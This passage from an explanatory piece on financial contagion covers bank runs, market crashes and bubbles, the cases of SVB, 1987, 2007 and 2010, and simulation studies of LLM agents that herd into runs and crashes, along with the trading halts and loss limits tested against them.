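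Differences in capability can't easily explain why these agents copied and Hansen and Lee's traders did not, since the traders were older models. The difference in tasks is a more likely explanation. The traders had a signal of known accuracy and could calculate an asset's value from it, but a list of 48 titles gives an agent no basis for choosing a song, so a count of earlier choices can easily tip the decision. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding, cited by Hashemi and colleagues, that models conform more to their peers when they are less certain. The traders also had to pay more for a popular asset, whereas agents could recommend a popular song as easily as an obscure one.

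Hussain and Nielbo compared ways of reducing conformity across 23 models, in work that Hashemi and colleagues also summarise. Most of these methods made the models less likely to follow their peers when the peers were right.

### Copying and reacting alike

Agents can make the same choice without copying if they react in the same way to the same information. One way to tell whether agents are copying is to hide their choices from one another, as Hashemi and colleagues did in the independent condition. When they split those agents randomly into two groups, both groups favoured nearly the same songs because the agents shared a model and had similar prompts. When agents could see the counts, populations built in the same way ended up with different hits because each population followed its own early choices.

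Hansen and Lee's traders show that agents can act alike without copying one another. The original signals were white for good news and blue for bad. When Hansen and Lee changed them to red for good news and green for bad, reversing the usual Western association, Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought on bad news and sold on good news in every decision. A market full of such agents would move in the wrong direction even if they could not see one another's trades.

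Copying can also make a small problem grow. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) notes that when agents respond to one another, total harm becomes "a fixed point rather than a sum". Suppose 1% of agents would take a harmful action on their own, and every 1% who take it lead another 0.8% to follow. The percentage who act, x, then satisfies x = 1 + 0.8x, so it settles at 5%. If the agents become more deferential under stress and 0.8 rises to 0.9, the share doubles to 10%. The paper shows that such a rise in deference can create a common component in the agents' behaviour even without a shared outside shock.

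## Bank runs: when a cautious withdrawal makes others withdraw

When depositors withdraw their money because others have, they make the bank more likely to fail. Even a groundless fear that a bank will fail can therefore cause it to fail.

Banks are vulnerable to runs because they promise to return deposits on demand but lend most of the money for years. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) presents the standard model of bank runs, in which a bank with sound loans can fail just because its depositors expect it to.

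### A bank with a hundred depositors

In a hypothetical example, 100 depositors each put 1 unit into a bank, which lends out all 100. The loans pay back 1.2 for each unit lent if the bank holds them to the end, but only 0.8 if it sells them early. Each depositor can withdraw 1 unit early or wait and share whatever the remaining loans pay at the end.

To pay out 1 unit early, the bank has to sell 1.25 units of loans, which would have paid 1.5 at the end. If w depositors withdraw, the others share 120 − 1.5w, so each of them gets

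(120 − 1.5w) / (100 − w).

| Early withdrawals (w) | Payment to each depositor who stays | Total value destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 20 | 1.13 | 10 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 20 |
| 60 | 0.75 | 30 |
| 80 | 0 | 40 |
| 100 | (nobody stays) | 40 |

A depositor who withdraws gets 1 unit as long as the bank still has loans to sell, so staying is better if fewer than 40 others withdraw and worse if more than 40 do. After 80 withdrawals the bank is empty, and anyone who hasn't been paid gets nothing.

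This bank has two Nash equilibria. If everyone else stays, a depositor gets 1.2 units by staying and 1 by withdrawing, so everyone stays. If everyone else withdraws, a depositor who stays gets nothing, while one who also tries to withdraw has an 80% chance of getting 1 unit, so everyone withdraws. All depositors are worse off in the second equilibrium, where they get 0.8 units on average instead of 1.2.

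Diamond and Dybvig's model also explains why such a fragile bank would exist. Some depositors will need their money early, and nobody can tell in advance which ones. A bank lets them share that risk. Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, gives an example in which 25 of 100 depositors need cash early. The bank pays 1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and can pay 1.813 to the rest if only those 25 withdraw. If the others expect more than about 56 withdrawals, they do better by withdrawing early too, and 79 withdrawals leave the bank with nothing. Loans in this example keep their full original value when sold early. The bank is fragile because it promises people who withdraw early more than the 1 unit they each deposited. Diamond and Dybvig note that the same analysis applies when selling early has a cost, as it does for the invented bank.

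### Why the losses jump

Each early withdrawal from the invented bank turns 1.5 units of future repayments into 1 unit of cash, destroying 0.5 units. The total harm from n withdrawals is therefore H(n) = 0.5n until the loans run out at the eightieth withdrawal, after which it stays at 40. Harm from litter in a park also rises in a straight line, but it doesn't level off.

A fixed per-action cost of 0.5 therefore gives the right total for any number of withdrawals up to 80, but it can't be used to predict how many there will be. Suppose that depositors can watch one another withdraw, and that anyone who would do equally well either way stays. If 40 people withdraw, the loss is 20 and the other 60 have no reason to follow. If one more person withdraws, each of the remaining 59 would do better by withdrawing too. They empty the bank, and the loss reaches 40. The forty-first withdrawal directly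 destroyed only 0.5 units, but it set off withdrawals that destroyed another 19.5.

The number of earlier withdrawals also determines who bears the loss. Each withdrawal reduces the group's total payout by 0.5. The first person to leave takes 1 instead of 1.2, losing 0.2, and the others lose 0.3 between them. If 60 people have already left, staying is worth only 0.75, so the next person gains 0.25 by leaving and the others lose 0.75 between them.

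Withdrawals are strategic complements for most but not all of this range. Goldstein and Pauzner, in *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, point out that the incentive to withdraw is greatest when the bank has only just run out of money. In the invented bank, someone who expects 80 others to withdraw gains 0.99 on average by joining them, because the bank can pay 80 of the 81. With 99 others in the queue, the gain falls to 0.8, but the bank has already failed by then.

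### Which outcome to expect

The two equilibria make a run possible but don't determine how likely it is. Diamond and Dybvig attribute runs to a shift in expectations, which might follow a bad earnings report, a run at another bank or even sunspots. The trigger need not be related to the bank's condition. Diamond explains that a newspaper story about a bank's troubles could start a run even if many readers knew it was false, because they might expect others to act on it. For the same reason, it used to make sense for a bank to have a lobby large enough to keep queues off the street, where passers-by might conclude that a run had begun.

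*Global games* are a method for trying to predict which equilibrium will occur. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced them in 1993, Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied them to currency crises in 1998, and Goldstein and Pauzner adapted them to banks. In the bank version, each depositor has a private estimate, with a small error, of how good the bank's loans are. Whatever the others do, a depositor does best to withdraw if the loans are bad enough and to stay if they are good enough.

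A depositor whose estimate is just above the hopeless range knows that many others probably have estimates inside it and will certainly withdraw, so she withdraws too. That gives people with slightly higher estimates a reason to withdraw, and so on upwards. A similar chain of reasoning starts from the excellent range and works downwards. Goldstein and Pauzner prove that the two chains meet at a single cutoff. Depositors who don't need their money early withdraw if their estimate is below the cutoff and stay if it is above.

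When the errors are tiny, a depositor exactly at the cutoff can't tell whether most estimates are above or below hers, so she treats every number of withdrawals as equally likely. In the invented bank, her average payoff over every number from 0 to 99 is 0.98 if she withdraws and 0.72 if she stays. For staying to be as good, the loans would have to pay about 1.62 per unit instead of 1.2. If depositors care only about their average payoff, this reasoning predicts a run on the bank, even though everyone would get 1.2 if they all stayed.

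Such a run is still a panic, because most people withdraw only out of fear that others will. Bad news about the loans matters mainly because it leads everyone to expect others to withdraw. Goldstein and Pauzner also find that runs become more likely when a bank promises more to people who withdraw early, although this promise is what makes deposits useful.

The prediction depends heavily on what each depositor knows. Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, object that it is hard to measure how noisy people's estimates are or which information everyone shares. In a modern run, depositors also learn from one another's messages, which change as the run develops. If everyone saw exactly the same information, there would be no private errors and both equilibria would return. Copies of one language model reading the same report may come close to that case. Angeletos and Pavan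 (2012), in *Selection-free predictions in global games with endogenous information and multiple equilibria*, instead look for predictions that hold whichever equilibrium occurs.

### Silicon Valley Bank

On 9 March 2023, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a California bank with many technology start-ups among its customers. Regulators closed it the next day. Rajan and Ruaño take these figures from the Federal Reserve's review of the failure. SVB had about $173 billion in deposits, so nearly a quarter left in one day. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022, mostly because they exceeded the $250,000 limit for federal insurance.

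SVB was already weakened when the run began. Interest rates had risen quickly, which cut the market value of the long-term bonds that SVB and many other banks held. Depositors had reason to worry about these losses, and because so little of their money was insured, they had reason to withdraw it before everyone else did. The run fits Goldstein and Pauzner's account, in which bad news sets off a panic, better than one in which sunspots do.

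Social media probably made the run on SVB faster. Cookson and colleagues, whose work Rajan and Ruaño summarise, found that activity on Twitter intensified the run and that banks more exposed to this discussion suffered more. Rajan and Ruaño also analysed the tweets themselves and found that a few accounts were responsible for most of the retweets about SVB. Diamond warned in 2007 that having a wide range of depositors protects a bank only if they don't all follow the same news source.

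Using payments data, Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner identified 22 banks with run-like outflows in March 2023. A small number of large depositors drove the outflows, rather than thousands of small savers reacting to posts, and the outflows were associated with weak balance sheets. A group of banks deposited $30 billion at First Republic, another bank in trouble, to restore confidence, but First Republic failed on 1 May.

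### Fifteen agents and a sound bank

Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, simulate a bank with 15 depositors, all AI agents running on the same model. The simulation, called FRAIL, lasts up to 12 rounds. For each unit deposited, agents get back 1 unit if they withdraw and 1.114 if they stay to the end and the bank survives. The bank has a little cash, and its other assets pay 1.131 per unit if it holds them and 0.85 if it sells them early. It becomes insolvent once depositors have withdrawn about 8.5 of the 15 units.

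In the baseline games, agents could not communicate. They saw the bank's finances and total withdrawals as of the previous round, and each gave a probability of withdrawing. The simulation used these probabilities to decide at random who withdrew. Nothing went wrong with the bank's assets, so it would have survived if everyone had stayed. But it failed in 27 of 35 games, or 77%.

The bank failed in all five baseline games with each of GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 Flash, but never with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Agents that all make the same choice always cause a jam on a crowded road, but in a bank they cause harm only if that choice is to withdraw.

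The prompt may have contributed to the failures. It included a reminder that heavy withdrawals in earlier rounds might indicate higher risk, but no matching reminder that the bank would survive if people stayed. When Fu and colleagues gave the bank more cash and better assets, it still failed in 17 of 20 baseline games with four of the models, so the result doesn't depend on a finely balanced set of numbers.

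They then tested three ways for agents to commit to staying. The bank could offer to pay depositors who promised not to withdraw, or it could ask them to sign an unpaid agreement that they could leave with one round's notice. In the third version, depositors could form their own coalition, which members could leave only after a delay of several rounds. The simulation enforced every commitment. The share withdrawn in the table is an average across the models.

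| Commitment available | Games in which the bank failed | Share of deposits withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 of 35 (77%) | 54% |
| Paid promise to the bank | 16 of 35 (46%) | 28% |
| Unpaid agreement with the bank | 10 of 35 (29%) | 30% |
| Depositor coalition | 9 of 35 (26%) | 18% |

Paying depositors helped least, partly because the bank had to count the promised payments among its debts. The bank used these offers sparingly, and they locked in an average of 8.9 units, compared with 11.9 for coalitions. Unpaid agreements and coalitions differed by only one game, which is too little to favor either.

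Some of the improvement arises because committed deposits cannot be withdrawn. Once a coalition has committed a little over 6.5 units, the remaining deposits are too few to make the bank insolvent. Agents committed 6.35 units on average in the first round. Their expectations also seem to have changed. Among agents who had not committed, the average probability of withdrawing stayed near 20% when coalitions were available but rose towards 53% in the baseline games. One uncommitted Claude Sonnet 5 agent gave a probability of 5%, citing 5.6 units of certified commitments under the unpaid agreement.

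That comparison is confounded because the agents who could see commitments also had more recent information than the baseline agents. The uncommitted agents may also have differed from those who joined. Still, the timing of commitments appears to matter. When some form of commitment was available, the bank survived in 58% of the games with the fewest early commitments and 91% of those with the most.

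Coalitions did not help every model. All nine bank failures in games with coalitions came from the two GPT models, and none came from the other five.

Fu and colleagues' crowdfunding game suggests why bank runs are so hard to stop. Fifteen backers together had to pledge at least 14 units to launch a project, so each had more reason to pledge if the others were likely to. Even with no commitments available, the project launched in 77% of games. An agent that waited for others lost a little time but did no lasting damage, because it could pledge in a later round. A depositor who withdraws from a bank, however, has already forced it to sell something.

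### Posts and shared customers

Rajan and Ruaño studied how a run spreads from one bank to another. They simulated three banks, modelled on SVB, First Republic and a safer regional bank, with 50 depositors each. In the version with LLM agents, GPT-4.1 mini decided whether each depositor withdrew. It could also write a short post for the depositor's contacts to read in the next round. Rajan and Ruaño based the pattern of contacts on Twitter data from March 2023.

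Trouble at SVB could reach First Republic through three channels. Depositors had contacts within their own bank, some depositors had accounts at more than one bank, and bad news about SVB could directly raise the perceived risk of failure elsewhere. The *spillover rate* sets the strength of this last effect. The table shows how often First Republic failed in 20 simulations of each combination.

| Channels switched on | First Republic failed |
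|---|---|
| Spillover of bad news | 5% |
| Contacts within each bank | 5% |
| Shared depositors | 20% |
| Contacts and shared depositors | 65% |
| All three | 85% |

The channels did much more damage together than separately. Shared depositors could spread a panic to First Republic, but it usually died out there unless they had contacts to pass it on to. A regulator who tested one channel at a time would have concluded that First Republic was fairly safe.

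Rajan and Ruaño also report a tipping point at a spillover rate of about 0.10, below which First Republic usually survived and above which it usually failed. Their figures support a steep rise in risk more clearly than they support that exact threshold. First Republic failed in 35–55% of simulations at a rate of 0.15 and in 80–100% at 0.30 across most settings. When contacts and shared depositors were set to the strengths estimated from the data, it failed in 65% of simulations even without spillover.

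These results are better evidence about the links between depositors than about language models. The tipping point appeared in about the same place when simple rules replaced the LLM agents. The single-bank prompt also told agents that they were more likely to withdraw if many others had done so or if their contacts were worried, which builds in some of the contagion. SVB's decline followed a script based on the real events.

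Rajan and Ruaño checked the LLM against people's first choices in a laboratory experiment on bank runs. Like the human players, it moved towards a safer bank and withdrew early more often when the risk was high, but its choices varied less than theirs. Unusually stubborn or inattentive depositors can slow a run, so a simulation without them may exaggerate how quickly one spreads.

### Promises that stop a run before it starts

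Some investment funds charge a withdrawal fee, which makes leaving more expensive. Deposit insurance and suspension of withdrawals instead remove the reason to fear what other depositors will do.

Under suspension, a bank announces that it will stop paying out after a certain number of withdrawals. If the invented bank sets the limit at 20, the 80 depositors who remain will each get 1.125 units at the end, even if all 100 try to leave. That is more than the 1 unit they would get by leaving, so depositors who believe the announcement have no reason to join a run, however many others they expect to join, and the bank never has to suspend payments.

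The limit works less well when the bank cannot predict how many people will really need their money. If 30 depositors have urgent bills and the limit is 20, ten of them cannot pay. Diamond and Dybvig show that no contract a bank on its own can offer fully solves this problem. Before deposit insurance, American banks suspended withdrawals to stop runs, and depositors disliked it. Diamond adds that the hard part is convincing people that the bank will suspend payments at the right time.

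Deposit insurance guarantees that depositors will get what the bank promised them. If a government guaranteed 1.2 to everyone who stayed in the invented bank, staying would pay more than leaving no matter how many others left. Like suspension, the guarantee costs nothing in this example if people trust it, because there is no run and the loans pay in full. Diamond and Dybvig argue that a government is best able to make this promise because it can raise taxes if it has to pay. A private insurer would need large reserves to make its promise as believable.

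Deposit insurance costs more in practice than in the model because real loans can go bad. Fully insured depositors also have little reason to care how much risk a bank takes, so Diamond and Dybvig expect that insurance would have to come with regulation. Limiting coverage gives some depositors a reason to watch the bank, but it also gives them a reason to run, as SVB's uninsured depositors did. Dybvig told the Olin Blog (2017) that deposit insurance is good and "complete deposit insurance is better".

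AI depositors may withdraw even when a guarantee makes staying their best choice. Rajan and Ruaño simulated depositors with LLM agents and stated in the prompts whether each depositor was insured. Insured depositors withdrew less than half as often as uninsured ones, but about a third still withdrew.

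## Market crashes: when the same selling rule pushes prices down

A bank pays depositors a fixed amount until it runs out of money, but investors who sell shares have no guaranteed price. Each sale tends to lower the price a little for the next seller, so if many investors follow a rule of selling when the price falls, their sales can trigger more selling.

### How a fall feeds itself

Suppose that N traders each sell b shares for every dollar the price falls, and that each share sold lowers the price by k dollars. Bad news then takes s dollars off the price. The traders respond by selling Nbs shares, which lowers the price by another Nbks dollars, and they respond to that fall in the same way. The total fall, F, is the first shock plus the effect of all the selling, so F = s + NbkF. This gives

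F = s / (1 − Nbk)

as long as Nbk is below 1. Nagaraj and Lee's example, in which every 1% of agents who act lead another 0.8% to follow, uses the same arithmetic.

The table takes b as 1, k as 0.001 and the first shock as $1.

| Traders with the rule | Total fall | Extra fall if one more trader joins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 | 0.1 cents |
| 500 | $2 | 0.4 cents |
| 900 | $10 | 10 cents |
| 990 | $100 | $11 |
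| 1,000 | no finite answer | |

The traders together do much more harm than the sum of what each would do alone, although they all follow the same modest rule. Selling one share directly lowers the price by 0.1 cents in every row. Including the further sales it triggers, it lowers the price by 0.2 cents with 500 traders and by 1 cent with 900.

The formula leaves out buyers. If bargain hunters buy 400 shares for every dollar the price falls, they cancel out 400 of the sellers, so 900 traders only double the shock instead of multiplying it by ten. The formula also sets no limit on how much traders can sell, whereas real traders run out of shares.

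Finally, the formula does not account for time. With 900 traders, the price has fallen by 6.9 times the shock after ten rounds of selling and is still falling, so buyers could arrive or an exchange could stop trading before the fall is complete. With 1,000 traders, each round is as large as the one before, and the price keeps falling until something outside the formula stops it.

### Portfolio insurance in 1987

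Portfolio insurance was a way for pension funds and other large investors to own shares while limiting their losses. Portfolio insurers sold as the market fell and bought back as it rose. This imitated a put option, which gives the holder the right to sell at a set price, and was supposed to cost less than buying one.

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which Nicholas Brady chaired, investigated the crash of October 1987 and found that a typical insurer's model required selling more than 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall in the market. Insurers were managing $60–90 billion of shares, so on average the rule required at least $1.2 billion of sales for each 1% fall. Some pension funds had also bought more shares during the earlier boom because they expected the insurance to protect them.

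The decline began on Wednesday 14 October, after news of an unexpectedly large trade deficit and a bill to remove tax benefits for corporate takeovers. The Dow Jones index stood above 2,500 that morning. The table shows the change in the index and the insurers' sales of index futures, which are contracts whose value follows a basket of shares.

| Day | Change in the Dow | Insurers' futures sales |
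|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 14 October | −95 points | $0.5 billion |
| Thursday 15 October | −57 points | $1.0 billion |
| Friday 16 October | −108 points | $2.1 billion |
| Monday 19 October | −508 points | $4.0 billion |

Monday's 22.6% fall was by far the largest one-day fall since at least the early 1920s. Insurers sold mostly futures, but other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which pushed share prices down too. Three insurers also sold nearly $2 billion of shares directly.

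By Friday's close, the insurers' rule called for at least $12 billion of sales, but they had made less than $4 billion, so they started Monday far behind. Over the weekend, one adviser told a client to sell 70% of its remaining shares. Other firms anticipated these sales and sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices. The task force concluded that insurers had relied on an "illusion of liquidity", since there were enough buyers for any one of them but not for all at once.

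On Tuesday, the main futures exchange stopped trading at 12:15 p.m., which shut out most of the insurers. The Dow rose 125 points in the next 45 minutes, then lost almost 100 points in the half hour after futures trading resumed. This suggests that the insurers were driving prices down, but the closure also removed the cheap futures that had been drawing buyers away from shares.

The Boston Fed's *Stock Market Crashes* (1993) describes this account, the "Cascade Theory", as perhaps the most widely held view of the crash. The GAO's *Preliminary Observations on the October 1987 Crash* (1988), a report for Congress, instead attributes the crash to a mix of macroeconomic, political, psychological and trading factors.

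Some evidence supports the broader explanation. London's market was already down 10% at midday on Monday, before New York opened, although some American funds were selling there to get out before other sellers. Among large institutions on the New York Stock Exchange that day, mutual funds sold about $2.2 billion of shares, more than portfolio insurers did. The shared rule therefore explains how fast and how far prices fell better than it explains why they began to fall.

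A member of the task force's staff is blunter in stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*. He writes that the firm that named portfolio insurance, along with its imitators, "sold the idea to too many investors".

### Similar funds in August 2007

In August 2007, a group of hedge funds suffered a crash that was barely visible in the wider market. They lost heavily on 7 and 8 August, although the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose on both days. The funds used mathematical models to buy some shares and bet against others by selling borrowed ones. They bought and sold about equal amounts, so a move in the whole market should have affected them little.

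In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007*, Khandani and Lo (2007) had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day it bought the shares that had done worse than average the day before and bet against those that had done better. Before trading costs, this earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995 but only 0.13% in 2007, as more money went into such strategies. Funds of this broad type held over $160 billion by the start of 2007.

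Funds borrowed more to keep up their returns. Khandani and Lo calculate that matching the strategy's 1998 returns in 2007 would have taken about $9 of long and short positions combined for each dollar of capital, instead of $2. With $8 of positions per dollar, the simulated strategy lost 4.6% on Tuesday 7 August, 11.3% on Wednesday and 11.4% on Thursday, then gained 23.7% on Friday.

They propose that at least one large fund had to sell quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. Its sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds also owned. It also bought back shares that it and those funds had bet against, which raised the prices of those shares. The other funds then lost money and cut their own positions. A fund with $8 of positions per dollar of capital has to close about $8 of them for every dollar it loses to return to its old ratio, so a small loss can lead to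 a lot of selling. The rebound on Friday fits this account, because prices would have been less likely to recover if bad news about the companies had caused the fall.

These funds arrived at similar portfolios by analysing the same historical data, often with the same commercial software, rather than by copying one another's trades. Khandani and Lo infer "a growing common component" in the funds' returns. In August 1998, when a crisis in bond markets ruined the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, the same simulated strategy showed no sign of stress. Fewer funds were following such strategies then, and they probably borrowed less.

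Khandani and Lo called their explanation tentative and later amended it. In a follow-up, Khandani and Lo (2011) found signs that the trouble had started in July. They also found that market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, pulled money out of the market from 8 August. With fewer buyers, the same sale lowers the price more, so the damage came partly from a rise in k and partly from the number of funds selling.

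### One large seller in 2010

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 began with a single large seller. At 2:32 p.m., with investors already nervous about European debt, a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, a type of index future, worth about $4.1 billion, according to a joint report by the US regulators SEC and CFTC that TraderPlanet quotes. Its program sold 9% of the previous minute's trading volume regardless of price or time and finished in 20 minutes, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. An earlier sale of the same size, in which the company considered price and time, took more than five hours.

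High-frequency traders and others bought the contracts at first. But trading volume rose, which made the program sell faster, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Selling under a rule tied to volume can lead to more selling, much as it can under a rule tied to price. If each contract that the program sells changes hands five more times within the minute, total volume and the program's rate of selling both settle at about 2.2 times their original levels.

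The Dow fell nearly 1,000 points and soon recovered most of the loss. Meanwhile, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices more than 60% away from their prices moments before. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

The 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the E-Minis traded that day, so it is hard to blame the program alone. CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". Buyers were already becoming scarce before the sale began, and traders who profit from price gaps between markets then spread the fall from futures to shares. The episode is weaker evidence about shared rules than 1987 or 2007, but it shows how much harm a rule that ignores price can do when others react to it.

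### Four hundred agents and a false headline

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, studied what would happen if LLM agents did the selling. They first showed three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a series of market snapshots and asked each to buy, sell or hold. The agent always owned 300 shares. Half of the prompts included an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company's accounts.

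DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the headline, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When they sold, they sold all or nearly all of their shares. Without the headline, the models differed more. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had just dropped 6% and its position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall but sometimes sold if it was already losing money.

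Wang and Saxena then put agents with these habits into a simulated market for one stock, worth $100 throughout. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, at staggered times. Simulated value traders bought whenever the price dropped below $100, and bought more the further it dropped. Each share sold moved the price more when the market was volatile.

The false headline hardly moved the price when there were no agents. With DeepSeek agents, the price fell by at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150 and 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, it fell that much in every run with every model. This is close to the threshold in the wild garlic example, although no single agent's sale was large.

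Much of the price drop came from how quickly the agents sold. Four hundred agents together own 120,000 shares. When Wang and Saxena had an ordinary seller sell that many over ten minutes, the price fell by only 2.6%. After the headline, the agents sold slightly fewer shares within about four minutes, and the price fell by 9.6% because the value traders could not buy quickly enough.

The agents could also make a crash worse without any false news. Wang and Saxena simulated a crash about the size of the one in 2010, in which the price fell 9.2% without agents. Adding DeepSeek agents, which tend to sell when they are losing, deepened the fall to 13.8% with 200 agents, 17.3% with 400 and 23.7% with 800. Luna agents had no effect because they ignored price changes, so a model that is dangerous after a headline can be harmless in a falling market.

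In this case, adding agents deepened the fall less than the feedback formula predicts. If 400 agents almost double a fall, the formula implies that 800 would multiply it by about 16, but they multiplied it by 2.6. The formula probably overestimates the fall because it doesn't account for agents running out of shares or value traders buying more as the price drops.

### Halts, limits and stop-losses

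After 1987, exchanges developed ways to pause trading during rapid sell-offs, according to Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987*. Wang and Saxena tested the rule that American exchanges now use to pause trading in large stocks. It keeps a stock's price within 5% of its average over the previous five minutes, and it stops trading if the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds.

The pause did not start in any of 300 runs with the false headline and 200 or 400 agents. The agents sold over about four minutes, so the five-minute average fell along with the price.

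Wang and Saxena also tested three controls applied outside the language model. An automatic halt blocked the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp one-minute price fall. A hard loss limit stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3% and capped its position at 300 shares. A source check prevented agents from acting on a headline until a second source confirmed it. The table gives the average size of the largest price fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

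| Control | False headline | Ordinary large sale | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no control | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Halt and loss limit | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Together, the halt and the loss limit kept the agents from causing or deepening a crash. The loss limit alone was less reliable after the headline, because agents sold before they had lost anything.

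The effect of a loss limit on the market depends on what agents do when they reach it. Many investors use a stop-loss, which sells a holding once its price falls to a certain level. When Wang and Saxena replaced the limit with a stop-loss at the same 3% threshold, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each wave of sales pushed more agents past their thresholds. Portfolio insurance was a more gradual version of the stop-loss. Either rule can protect one investor, but a population of agents is safer if those that reach their limit stop trading and keep their shares.

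Automatic halts can also trigger when there is no shock. In an hour without one, the halt stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. A less sensitive trigger reduced these false alarms to 0.2 for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini.

Wang and Saxena also tested whether a halt traps investors when bad news is true, by cutting the stock's real value by 8%. Without controls, the agents' selling pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners did worse than if they had kept the stock. With the halt and the loss limit, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

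### From a simulated market to a real one

Wang and Saxena could isolate the agents' effect by simulating the same hour of trading with and without them, keeping the random price movements identical. Nobody can rerun October 1987 without portfolio insurance to make the same comparison. Their result also doesn't depend on having measured the agents' habits in advance. When Luna made each decision live, using prices its own agents had already moved, the headline caused a crash in nine of ten runs with 200 agents and all five with 400.

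The simulation cannot show how many agents would crash a real market, because the number depends on the simulation's settings. With twice as many value traders, 200 DeepSeek agents never caused a crash after the headline, though 400 always did. Timing had an even larger effect. When each agent made decisions at its own interval of one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, but 600 did in 97%.

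Mixing the three models barely helped after the headline, since all three tended to sell. Giving the agents five investor personalities helped when there were 200 agents, but 400 agents still crashed the market every time. The personalities also deepened the 2010-sized crash, because Luna agents with a momentum trader's personality sold as prices fell.

The simulated value traders are probably too dependable, because they keep buying however far the price falls, whereas real market makers withdrew in 2007. On the other hand, a real company could deny a false report within minutes, and human investors might buy once they realised it was false.

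Replaying real events has a different weakness, because the outcome may be in a model's training data. Wang and Saxena showed the models a false tweet from 2013 about explosions at the White House, which hackers had posted from the Associated Press's account. When the tweet named Barack Obama, Gemini often identified the hoax and sold in 28% of cases. When the tweet said "the President" instead, Gemini sold in 96% of cases. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews other evidence that models can recall exact market figures from before their training ended, even when instructed not to. An agent that handles a famous crash well may therefore do badly in a new one.

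Agents also don't always fall for false news as readily as these three models did. In one study that Ren and colleagues review, 69% of false items reached the agent's decision but only 27% changed its trade.

### Bubbles among language models

The same feedback can push prices up. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, a project led by a different Saxena, repeated a laboratory experiment in which groups of people had produced large price bubbles. Six agents forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods and earned more when their forecasts were accurate. Higher forecasts led to more demand, so the price depended on the forecasts themselves:

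price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05.

The 3 is the average dividend, and the 1.05 reflects a 5% interest rate. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is also what the asset's dividends are worth. The agents knew the dividend and the interest rate, but not the formula.

An agent that values the asset correctly can still earn nothing. Suppose five agents keep forecasting 70 and one keeps forecasting 60, the correct value. The price is then about 68. Forecasts that miss by more than 7 get no reward, so the agent forecasting 60 gets none, while the others get about 91% of the maximum. High forecasts are therefore strategic complements, meaning that an agent has more to gain from forecasting high when others do too.

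Earlier experiments had mostly found that language models produce fewer bubbles than people do, or none. Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models, with six copies of one model in each market. With some models, the price settled at the correct value, but others produced bubbles like those in the human experiment. The team counted a bubble only if the price stayed above 300, five times the asset's value, for at least three periods.

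Mixing models made the outcome harder to predict. Groups with the same mix of models sometimes settled near 60 and sometimes produced repeated bubbles, even when only a minority of the agents came from models that form bubbles by themselves. Some of the most advanced models forecast the correct value when grouped with copies of themselves but followed the trend when other agents did. This could raise their profits at the expense of less capable agents, but it could also make prices more volatile.

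## How alike AI agents choose, and when that does harm

In Wang and Saxena's study, a false headline crashed the market even when the agents ran on three different models, because all three tended to sell. Mixing agents protects a market only if they choose differently at the critical moment. Researchers can measure how much their choices differ, and the results since 2025 are mostly discouraging.

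### Why copies of a typical person are not a crowd

Language models' responses vary less than people's, even when they closely match the average person's. In a number-choosing game described in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025), a model often picked 33, 50 and 66, as people did, but it picked less popular numbers much less often than they did. The agents in *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) reproduced the main effects of a human experiment well, but their responses varied 20 to 300 times less than people's.

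Giving each copy of an AI agent its own personality doesn't fully stop the copies from choosing alike. Weatherhead, Belbasis and Newell (2026), in *Imperfectly Imperfect*, assigned agents different reasoning styles and personalities and gave them the same tests as 473 adults. On a test with questions that had a tempting wrong answer, 49% to 85% of the agents got full marks in three of the runs, compared with under 10% of the people.

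Suppose 60% of people would sell after a piece of news and 40% would hold. A model that always makes the most common human choice will sell every time, so 1,000 copies of it will all sell, while only 600 of 1,000 people would.

### What averaging removes

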